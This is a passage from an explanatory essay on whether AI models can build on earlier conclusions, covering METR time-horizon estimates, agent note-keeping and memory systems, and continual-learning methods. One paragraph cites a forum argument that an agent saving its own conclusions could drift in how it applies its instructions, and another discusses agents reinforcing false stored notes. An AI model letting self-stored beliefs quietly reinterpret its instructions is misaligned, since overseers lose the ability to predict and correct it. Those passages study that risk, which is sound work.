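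Voting may even get in the way of discovery. It picks the answer the model gives most often, so it works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model found a new idea in one attempt out of 20 and gave the same conventional answer in the other 19, the vote would almost always discard the idea. A reliable way to recognise good ideas could keep the idea from being discarded, but many research problems don't have one.

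### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks don't have a fixed, countable number of steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long people take to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents attempt each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

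*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of models' time horizons: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Models do far worse if they can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's horizon under that condition at about three minutes, with a doubling time of about a year.

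In March 2025, METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March 2026, it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models. Lee's figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are 14 months apart, imply a doubling about every three and a half months.

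The latest horizons are much less certain than these figures suggest. METR needs both tasks that a model solves and harder ones that it fails to locate the 50 per cent point. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of at least 16 hours. It warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Above 16 hours, a difference between two models may depend on a few tasks.

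*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

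### Two forecasts from February 2025

Rafael Harth, who proposed the three types of sequential reasoning, guessed in February 2025 that the best models could manage about four dependent steps. He expected the number of reliable steps to grow at a roughly constant rate. Because people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps, the length of tasks models could do, measured in human time, would grow somewhat faster than linearly, but not exponentially. He thought difficulty would grow exponentially with the length of an argument, and pointed out that DeepSeek's reasoning model kept rechecking conclusions that were already right. He allowed that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models could go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two years.

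Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that horizons were doubling about every four months, or every six on a conservative estimate. He estimated the current horizon at about one hour for software tasks and 30 minutes for mathematics. Another commenter thought 15 minutes was more accurate for software.

Greenblatt's one-hour horizon would reach 8 hours by February 2026 if it doubled every four months, and 4 hours at his conservative rate of doubling every six months. METR's estimate for that month was 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5, so his faster rate fits the data and his conservative one was slightly too slow. Harth expected that horizons would not grow exponentially, and so far he has been wrong within the range METR can measure.

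His forecast about steps is harder to test. If "every so many months" means every three months, four steps in February 2025 become eight a year later. By then GPT-5 had carried out more than 2,000 steps of the running total, but it had instructions for those steps. In Harth's card puzzle, the solver has to think of each step, and neither Sinha and colleagues nor METR counts steps of that kind.

METR's November results fit Harth's view that benchmarks mostly test the easiest of his types of reasoning, since models did worst where success was hardest to verify. But the results show only that models are currently weaker at judgement, not how fast they are improving at it, and a skill can start low and still double every few months.

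Some evidence of slower growth comes from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle are much shorter in real work than on METR's benchmark. He reports that in OpenAI's internal data, the length of task models can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. That finding covers only four months at one company, but data like this could show whether Greenblatt's trend extends beyond tidy tasks.

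### Human time and dependent steps

Human time is an imperfect measure of how many steps depend on one another. A programmer might spend two hours writing 20 similar but independent tests, or two hours fixing a series of bugs, each of which only shows up once the previous one is fixed. METR tries to exclude the first kind of work. For example, it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But a task that is hard to split may still be mostly reading and typing, and METR doesn't count how many of its steps depend on earlier ones.

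In METR's results, the number of steps seems to explain only part of the difficulty. If every two-hour task contained the same number of equally risky steps, a model with a horizon of about two hours would succeed on each of them roughly half the time. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the task set METR used at the time. Among tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from random slips that built up over time.

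Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly got harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but got steadily harder above 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if the doubling time is constant, the improvement needed for each doubling can differ greatly.

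The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but it could also be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

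Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's sample of people is small and biased and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways, including that a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few of them. This difference matters because the compounding formula assumes that one error ruins the whole task. An agent that can run its program, see it fail and try again may complete a long task despite many errors, but it might not get far in work where a mistake does serious damage or goes unnoticed for weeks.

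METR's tasks are also self-contained, and the contractors start them with little or no background, like new employees. Someone who had worked on the same software for two years would often finish sooner, because she would already know how its parts fit together and which repairs had failed before. The time horizon measures how much a model can do without that knowledge.

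## Can notes and long contexts carry conclusions from one task to the next?

A programmer who has worked on the same software for two years carries most of what she knows about it in her head, but a model with fixed weights has to get that knowledge from text and files that its harness supplies.

Suppose the bookkeeper's company has an agent match bank deposits to invoices. An invoice for £500 has no matching deposit, but the bank statement shows an unexplained deposit of £490. After an hour of searching, the agent finds that the firm handling card payments keeps 2 per cent of each sale.

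To avoid repeating that hour next month, the agent has to choose what to record, since most of the hour went on dead ends. It summarises the useful part: "Card deposits arrive 2 per cent below the invoice because the payment firm deducts its fee." The harness indexes the note so it can be found later. When a deposit of £1,470 arrives, the harness retrieves the note and puts it in the context window, and the agent reuses the note to look for an invoice for £1,500. If the fee rises to 3 per cent, the agent has to revise the note.

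The conclusion can get lost at any of these points. If an agent records only "the £490 deposit belongs to the £500 invoice", without the rule it used to match them, the note won't help with the next deposit. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a general trade-off. As knowledge moves from the weights to stored files and then to the context window, it takes fewer resources to write and is easier for people to inspect, but recall becomes less dependable.

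### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest approach is to record nothing separately and leave the whole history in the context window. Every new token can then draw on any earlier passage through attention. To avoid processing the history again for each token, the software keeps two vectors for every earlier token in each layer: a key, which the model uses to score how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the content to take in. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Its size per token is:

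2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value, and the heads are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. An open model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. It needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token, so a million tokens take about 330 GB. The model's weights take only 140 GB at the same precision. One copy of the weights can serve many users, but each user with a different history needs a separate cache.

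Some designs use much less memory. Storing each number in one byte halves the cache to about 164 GB. Limiting 60 of the 80 layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens instead shrinks it to about 83 GB, and both changes together bring it to about 41 GB. But with the second change, most of the layers can no longer access older text directly.

Long histories also take time to process. Each token attends to all the tokens before it, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. A provider can save the cache and reuse it when the same text comes up again. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with GPT-5.1 in which 91.8 per cent of input tokens came from a saved cache, cutting the cost of input by 82.6 per cent. Reuse works best when the notes rarely change. Each token's vectors depend on the text before it, so an edit near the beginning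 means the model must process everything after it again.

A model may not be able to use all of a history, even one that fits in the window. *GenericAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve from their own experience, describes three problems that make one another worse: passages in the middle of a long input are the hardest to find, irrelevant passages compete for attention, and the model can effectively use a smaller share of the window as the input grows. Smaller models in the running-total experiments showed a similar loss.

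Harnesses therefore try to limit what is in the context window. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents as their contexts grow, compares several ways to do this. The harness can delete old material by fixed rules, tell the model how much space is left, or let it keep files outside the window. The model can also write code that calls its tools and returns only the final result. For example, an agent that needs the total of 500 invoices can run a script that adds them up, without reading the invoices itself.

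### Finding the right note

An agent that keeps notes outside its context window needs a way to choose which ones to read. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software converts each note into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. It does the same with the new task, then gives the model the notes whose vectors are most similar to the task's.

Searching notes by similarity in meaning can miss useful ones. The note about card fees closely resembles a question about a missing card payment. It is much less similar to a request to explain why declared sales exceed the money in the bank, even though the fees may explain the difference. An agent that doesn't know the note exists has no reason to search for it another way.

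The problem gets worse when a conclusion rests on several others. If a task needs five notes and the search has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the agent gets all five only 59 per cent of the time.

Hou and colleagues report that retrieval also deteriorates as a collection ages. Outdated entries start to dominate the results, poor ones accumulate, and the agent becomes less consistent between sessions. They conclude that a memory system has to forget deliberately. One system they describe, MemoryBank, strengthens important memories and lets redundant ones fade, following a curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed for human forgetting.

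ChatGPT users could see the effects of retrieval in 2025, after OpenAI let the chatbot draw on past conversations. A commenter on the forum post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* observed that the model's answers either clearly used something from an earlier session or showed no trace of it, and that they drew on only a few sessions at a time. The commenter, an outsider judging from the product's behavior, took this as a sign of retrieval, because a model fine-tuned on the conversations would probably show vague traces of many of them.

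### Lessons that an agent writes for itself

An agent can turn its past records into general lessons, which take up less space and may help with more tasks. Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, Reflexion, in 2023. After a failed attempt, a Reflexion agent writes down what went wrong and uses that text when it tries again.

Over many tasks, an agent has to combine new lessons with old ones. It could have the model rewrite the whole set of lessons each time, but each rewrite may lose some details. If each rewrite kept 99 per cent of the details, about 55 per cent would remain after 60 rewrites.

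The loss can also be sudden, which Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They followed an agent that used an existing method called Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored with no notes. This is a single case, but the risk applies to any system that lets a model replace all its notes at once.

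Their own method, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), avoids complete rewrites. It keeps the notes as a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. The same model then plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the notes in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector examines the attempt and works out lessons from its successes and errors, in up to five rounds of refinement.
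3. The Curator turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, adds them to the list and updates the counts on existing entries. The program also compares the entries' embeddings and removes near-duplicates.

An unusually short response from the model can now spoil a new entry but can't erase the old ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated applications such as email. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial reports, choosing from 139 labels, and in Formula it does financial calculations. In some runs the agent built its notes beforehand on training tasks, and in others it kept updating them during the test.

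| Method | AppWorld (average) | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without lessons | 42.4% | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE, notes built beforehand, correct answers supplied | 59.4% | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE, notes built beforehand, no answers supplied | 57.2% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE, notes updated during the test, no answers supplied | 59.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated during the test, no answers supplied | 51.9% | 68.3% | 62.5% |

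The 59.5 per cent on AppWorld comes from an agent that began the test with notes from training tasks. An agent that began with an empty list of notes reached 56.1 per cent, still a large gain over the model without notes.

Having the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works. On FiNER, an agent gets no such signal from a wrong label, and without the correct answers, both methods that updated their notes during the test did worse than the model with no notes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misleading lessons that entered the notes when reliable feedback was missing.

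These results show that written lessons can carry over to new tasks of the same kind, but not how many of the lessons built on earlier ones or how long those chains of lessons were.

Zhang and colleagues also disagree with some common advice about length. They argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with short summaries, because the model can pick out what is relevant. They accept that a game with one fixed strategy may need only a single rule. *GenericAgent* instead recommends balancing completeness against brevity. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, advises users to keep each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. Part of the disagreement may come from what the files are for, since a model can ignore most entries in a reference list but has to follow every standing instruction.

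### Skills stored as code

An agent can also store a procedure as a program. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, did this while playing the computer game Minecraft. Hou and colleagues point out that each skill is a separate piece of code, so learning a new one does not interfere with the old ones.

Code is well suited to building on earlier results. The bookkeeper's agent could write a function that converts a card deposit to the full invoice amount, a second that uses the first to match deposits to invoices, and a third that uses the second to produce the month-end report. The dependency depth is 3, and the agent can run the third function without working out the first two again. It can also test each function on past months before relying on it.

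Corrections spread through code more easily than through text. When the fee changes to 3 per cent, the agent edits one function, and the other two give correct results the next time they run. Suppose it had instead written three notes: one with the fee, one with the expected annual cost of card payments, and one with a recommended price rise based on that cost. Correcting the first would leave the other two out of date unless the agent had recorded what they depended on and then updated them.

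However, Hou and colleagues argue that a skill library built for one software framework, or a rule file written for one project, is less useful in a different setting. The experiment in which two models benefited from each other's rules doesn't contradict this, because the rules were given to a different model but used for the same kind of task.

### What deployed agents do between sessions

Claude Code combines several of these methods. Users can write standing instructions, and the agent also keeps its own notes by default in sessions on a user's own computer. The notes cover the user's preferences, corrections and current work, as well as where to find outside information. The agent is supposed to leave out anything it could work out from the code.

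At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file, whichever limit comes first. The detailed notes are in separate files, and the model uses the index instead of a similarity search to choose which ones to open. It may therefore miss a useful note if the index entry is badly written. If the index grows past the limit, the software prompts the model to shorten it, because the next session won't load the rest.

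Anthropic also reorganises notes in the background for Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had announced the feature, called "dreaming", at a developer conference. Anthropic's developer guide, *Dreams*, explains that agents gradually fill their memory with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. A dream is a job that reads the existing memory and the records of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new version of the memory. It merges duplicates, replaces old values and adds patterns it finds across sessions. A dream usually takes minutes to hours, and the feature is still a research preview.

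A dream rebuilds the whole memory, so it could in principle lose details in the way Zhang and colleagues observed. By default, it leaves the old version intact, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. A setting described in Anthropic's technical reference lets the dream overwrite the old version instead. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can trace each memory to the agent and session it came from and restore earlier versions.

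Public evidence on how much dreaming helps is thin. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the legal software company Harvey's agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its tests. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the original completion rate, so the rate could have risen from 1 per cent to 6 per cent or from 15 to 90.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a similar process of the same name in ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts during conversations, mostly when users asked it to, and many of those facts later became outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats, and in June 2026 it began introducing a system built mainly on that process. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

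Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* lists OpenAI's internal scores for its 2025 and 2026 memory systems. Recall of facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and accuracy when the system had to account for the passage of time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. The tests mainly cover personal facts and preferences, so they are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT can build on a conclusion it reached earlier.

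OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a more cautious version in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a feature that was off by default and extracted notes from a conversation only after it had been idle for some time. Codex then consolidated these with notes from other conversations, and users could choose different models for extraction and consolidation. OpenAI advised teams to use ordinary documentation for any rule that must always apply.

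Hou and colleagues argue that most improvement outside a model's weights is not yet continual learning in the full sense, because people revise the rule files and tool lists. Features that let agents write and reorganise their own notes weaken that argument. The paper's other objections still apply, including that such methods are immature and that stored skills transfer poorly.

### Wrong notes and skill that nobody can write down

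If the bookkeeper's agent had misunderstood the £490 deposit, it might have written "this customer underpays by 2 per cent". The next month it would find the note, see another deposit 2 per cent below the invoice and take that as confirmation. It might then record that the customer is unreliable. Hou and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop, in which an agent stores an error and uses it to interpret new experience. The false conclusion can become harder to spot as more notes depend on it.

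A date or a link to the original session can help someone trace the error, but only if they have a reason to check. ACE partly checks its notes by counting their helpful and harmful uses. Zhang and colleagues found that the method tolerated a fair amount of bad reflection, and that the agent did worse than the model without notes only when every update was deliberately harmful. But the counts also depend on feedback, and the customer's next deposit would make the false note seem helpful.

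Stored conclusions can also affect what an agent tries to do. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* gives the example of an agent that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and saves that belief. The agent would then apply its instruction to be helpful and honest to people very differently, even though the instruction hadn't changed. The post argues that developers would find it hard to block such conclusions without also blocking useful learning, and proposes testing the effect with existing agents in simulated environments.

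Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. According to the same post, a person who can't form new memories could do simple office work from written instructions, but almost every job has subtleties that workers normally learn through practice. More detailed instructions can cover some of them, but the writer has to notice and describe each one.

Hou and colleagues cite a related argument that written summaries work much less well outside fields like software engineering, where most of the work is already text. A summary may omit the reason for a choice, and an agent that later reads only the summary may undo an improvement that took a long time to find. The bookkeeper's note could be shortened to "divide card deposits by 0.98", which would work just as well until the fee changed. An agent with only the shorter version would then have to rediscover the fee.

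## Can a model store new learning in its weights without losing old learning?

If the rule about card fees were in the model's weights, the bookkeeper's agent wouldn't need to keep it in a note or search for it. But a network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on the rule can also change its answers to unrelated questions.

### Forgetting with two weights

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the problem. For an input (x₁, x₂), its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 1, so the input (1, 1) gives 2, which is the right answer for an old task. In a new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3.

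Training changes a weight only if that weight affected the answer. The second number in the new input is 0, so w₂ stays at 1 while w₁ rises to 3. With weights (3, 1), the model gets the new task right, but the old input now gives 4.

The weights (3, −1) would satisfy both tasks, because 3 − 1 = 2. Training on the new example alone can't reach them, because it doesn't change w₂. Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, does change it. If training starts at (3, 1) and alternately corrects the error on the old example and then on the new one, the weights move to (2, 0), (3, 0), (2.5, −0.5) and (3, −0.5), and continue to approach (3, −1).

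Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, and it lost that ability while learning to add two.

After very long training on a changing series of tasks, a network may also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues documented it in *Nature* in 2024. A system that learns for years has to avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity, and preventing one can cause the other. For example, freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting but also stops the model from storing anything new in them.

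### The main remedies

Replay, which mixes old data into the new training data, is the most direct remedy, and it works at a fairly large scale. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters trained on new text mixed with a small amount of the old, and lost almost no performance on the original kind of text. According to *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the drawback is that someone has to store the old data, which may be private. The amount of data to replay also grows as the model learns more.

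A second approach penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly weight i affects the old outputs. Once F is known, the method needs no old examples.

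In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally for the old input, so F is 1 for each. If the new error is ½(w₁ − 3)² and λ is 1, w₁ settles at 2 and w₂ stays at 1. The new answer is then 2 instead of 3, and the old one is 3 instead of 2. A larger λ makes the old answer more accurate and the new one less accurate. No value of λ leads to (3, −1), which gives both correct answers, because the formula treats each weight separately and penalizes any change to w₂. A penalty that recorded how every pair of weights acts together would allow that change, but for 7 billion weights it would need a table with about 49 billion billion entries.

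Adapters leave the original weights unchanged. In the example, an adapter could add (2, 0) to the weights for the new task only, and both answers would be right. If the adapter stayed on for the old task, the answer would be 4 again, so the system needs a way to decide when to use it. Adapters also have limited room for new knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that LoRA adapters forget less than full fine-tuning but also learn less.

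### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues propose changing only the few weights that a new fact uses and that other knowledge rarely needs. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a model with 1.3 billion parameters with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up a small number of slots and combines their contents. Training on every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore score each slot:

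score = (the slot's share of look-ups in the new batch) × log(1,001 / (b + 1))

In this formula, b is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, in which the model used the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 gets log(1) = 0, so training never changes it. For a slot used in only 9, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 per batch in the main experiment on facts.

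In that experiment, the model learned 1,000 quiz facts one after another. Lin and colleagues then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, by 71 per cent with LoRA and by 11 per cent with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse method used a different training algorithm from the other two. When it used the same one, it forgot more, but still less than they did.

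Most existing models have no memory slots, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding them to already trained models. It again reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning sharply lowered scores on school mathematics.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training examples also affects forgetting, even when all the weights can change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce answers from an outside source, and for reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and received a reward for each correct one.

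The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on older, unrelated tasks. With reinforcement learning, scores on the older tasks hardly changed as scores on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with large losses on the older ones, and in mathematics even small gains came with substantial losses.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the ones it originally gave. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

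KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum runs over possible answers y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives y, and π(y) is the probability after training. If a model starts at 50:50 between two answers, a shift to 60:40 gives a divergence of 0.02 and a shift to 90:10 gives 0.51. A curve based on the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small network that classified images, and 71 per cent in the language models.

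Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it strengthens answers the model already gives. In the image experiment, the network was given a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the image showed an even one, or any odd digit if it showed an odd one. Suppose that for an image of a 4 it answers "4" 60 per cent of the time, "8" 20 per cent and "7" 20 per cent. Rewarding correct answers removes "7" and moves the other two towards 75 and 25 per cent. Supervised training might use the label "0" every time, which is also correct but trains the network towards an answer it almost never gave.

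Two checks support this explanation. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels as close as possible to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A language model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning.

Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. A measure that weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, explained 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the image experiment. This can happen because a larger change in the weights can cause less forgetting. In the two-weight model, (3, −1) is further from the starting weights than (3, 1), but only (3, 1) makes the old answer wrong.

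The researchers don't know why a larger divergence on one task damages others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, which is often missing.

### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation fine-tuning gets some of the same benefit from demonstrations alone. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles:

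1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is nearly the same model, also has an expert's answer to that question in its context. It gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student trains on text it writes itself, and the teacher's corrections stay fairly close to what the model would have written. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. When the teacher used the student's current weights instead, small random changes compounded and training became unstable.

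The main tests used a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. "Old" is its average score on six general benchmarks.

| Training | Science: new | old | Tool use: new | old | Medicine: new | old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

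When one model learned the three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next.

The method also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its original training had ended. The model then answered 89 per cent of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9 per cent after training on the articles alone. When given the right article to read, the model scored 91 per cent. These scores do not measure whether the model can use such facts as premises in longer reasoning.

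Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn in context. On the science task, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. The dependence on in-context learning probably limits what the method can teach, because a teacher model that can't use a demonstration has little to teach the student. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning.

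Later work tries to explain and adjust the method. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of old reasoning paths towards zero where they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation changes only a small part of the network of possible steps. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method treats the teacher's answer as the complete target, which favours new learning over stability, and proposes making the teacher's influence adjustable.

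### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, a system from MIT researchers in which the model, rather than an expert, writes the training examples. The model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", the text it is then fine-tuned on. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that most improve the model's later answers.

A single edit can help, but when the researchers tested SEAL on a series of edits, each on new material, performance on the earlier material gradually declined. They had not trained SEAL to retain what it learned, so this result is a baseline that could improve. One remedy they suggest is for the model to write test questions while it still has the original text, so that later edits can be checked against them.

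*STABLE* (2025) adds a check before each edit takes effect. If an edit would cause too much forgetting, the system rejects it or scales it down. A system that trained on its own conclusions over many rounds would need this kind of protection, since each round could damage the earlier conclusions the system was building on.

### Updates that barely forget

Forgetting is much milder when new data resembles the old. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after the models' original training data ended. Every model's average score on 13 general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of its original score. Five of the six models improved on questions about recent news, and five on questions about older news.

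Only 30 to 40 per cent of the pages came from addresses that no earlier web crawl had visited. The rest came from addresses crawled before, so the new data included a good deal of unplanned replay. The study therefore shows that routine updates can be safe when they include familiar material. It is less informative about a model that learns one company's unusual procedures from a few hundred records.

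The averages also hide losses on individual questions. On true-or-false questions about older news, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 26 per cent and from right to wrong on 9.3 per cent. Some of these changes may be due to guessing, but a system that relies on a particular earlier conclusion must retain it regardless of its average score.

The study also provides weak evidence of lost plasticity. With one exception, models originally trained on more text relative to their size gained less from the new text. The study can't establish the cause because it compared only six models, which also differed in other ways.

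Some measured forgetting may be recoverable. Hou and colleagues cite work on "spurious forgetting", where a model keeps the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. The self-distillation experiments fit this idea. After supervised fine-tuning on science questions, the model's score for following explicit instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3 per cent, while its score on the knowledge benchmark MMLU fell only from 71.7 to 64.6.

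### Memory that changes while the model reads

In the methods above, training happens separately from use. Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model processes its input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a version for long texts. As the model reads, it predicts each next token and uses its errors to adjust these weights, which then hold a compressed form of the text. The original training optimises the starting weights so that these adjustments work well.

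The researchers tested models with 3 billion parameters, whose predictions benefited from longer contexts as much as those of a model with full attention. The time per token stayed constant however long the text was, which made the method 2.7 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adds a step in which the model selects the relevant passages, then trains only on those.

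Google researchers took a related approach in Titans, which they tested with up to 760 million parameters. The model includes a small memory network whose weights change as it reads. Surprising input changes these weights more, and older content gradually fades. The same group's Nested Learning (2025) generalises this to parts that update at different speeds, so that slow parts can keep what fast parts overwrite. Their experimental model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters.

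Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses a second network to read each new document and produce a LoRA adapter for the main model in a single pass. This avoids training on each document. The main tests used a model with about 2 billion parameters.

None of these designs guarantees that what the model learns lasts beyond the session. Test-time training normally adapts the weights to one input, then restores the original weights before the next. A harness could save the changed weights or, more easily, a Doc-to-LoRA adapter. But combined changes from many sessions could interfere with one another, as the edits in SEAL did.

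### The Berkeley comparison

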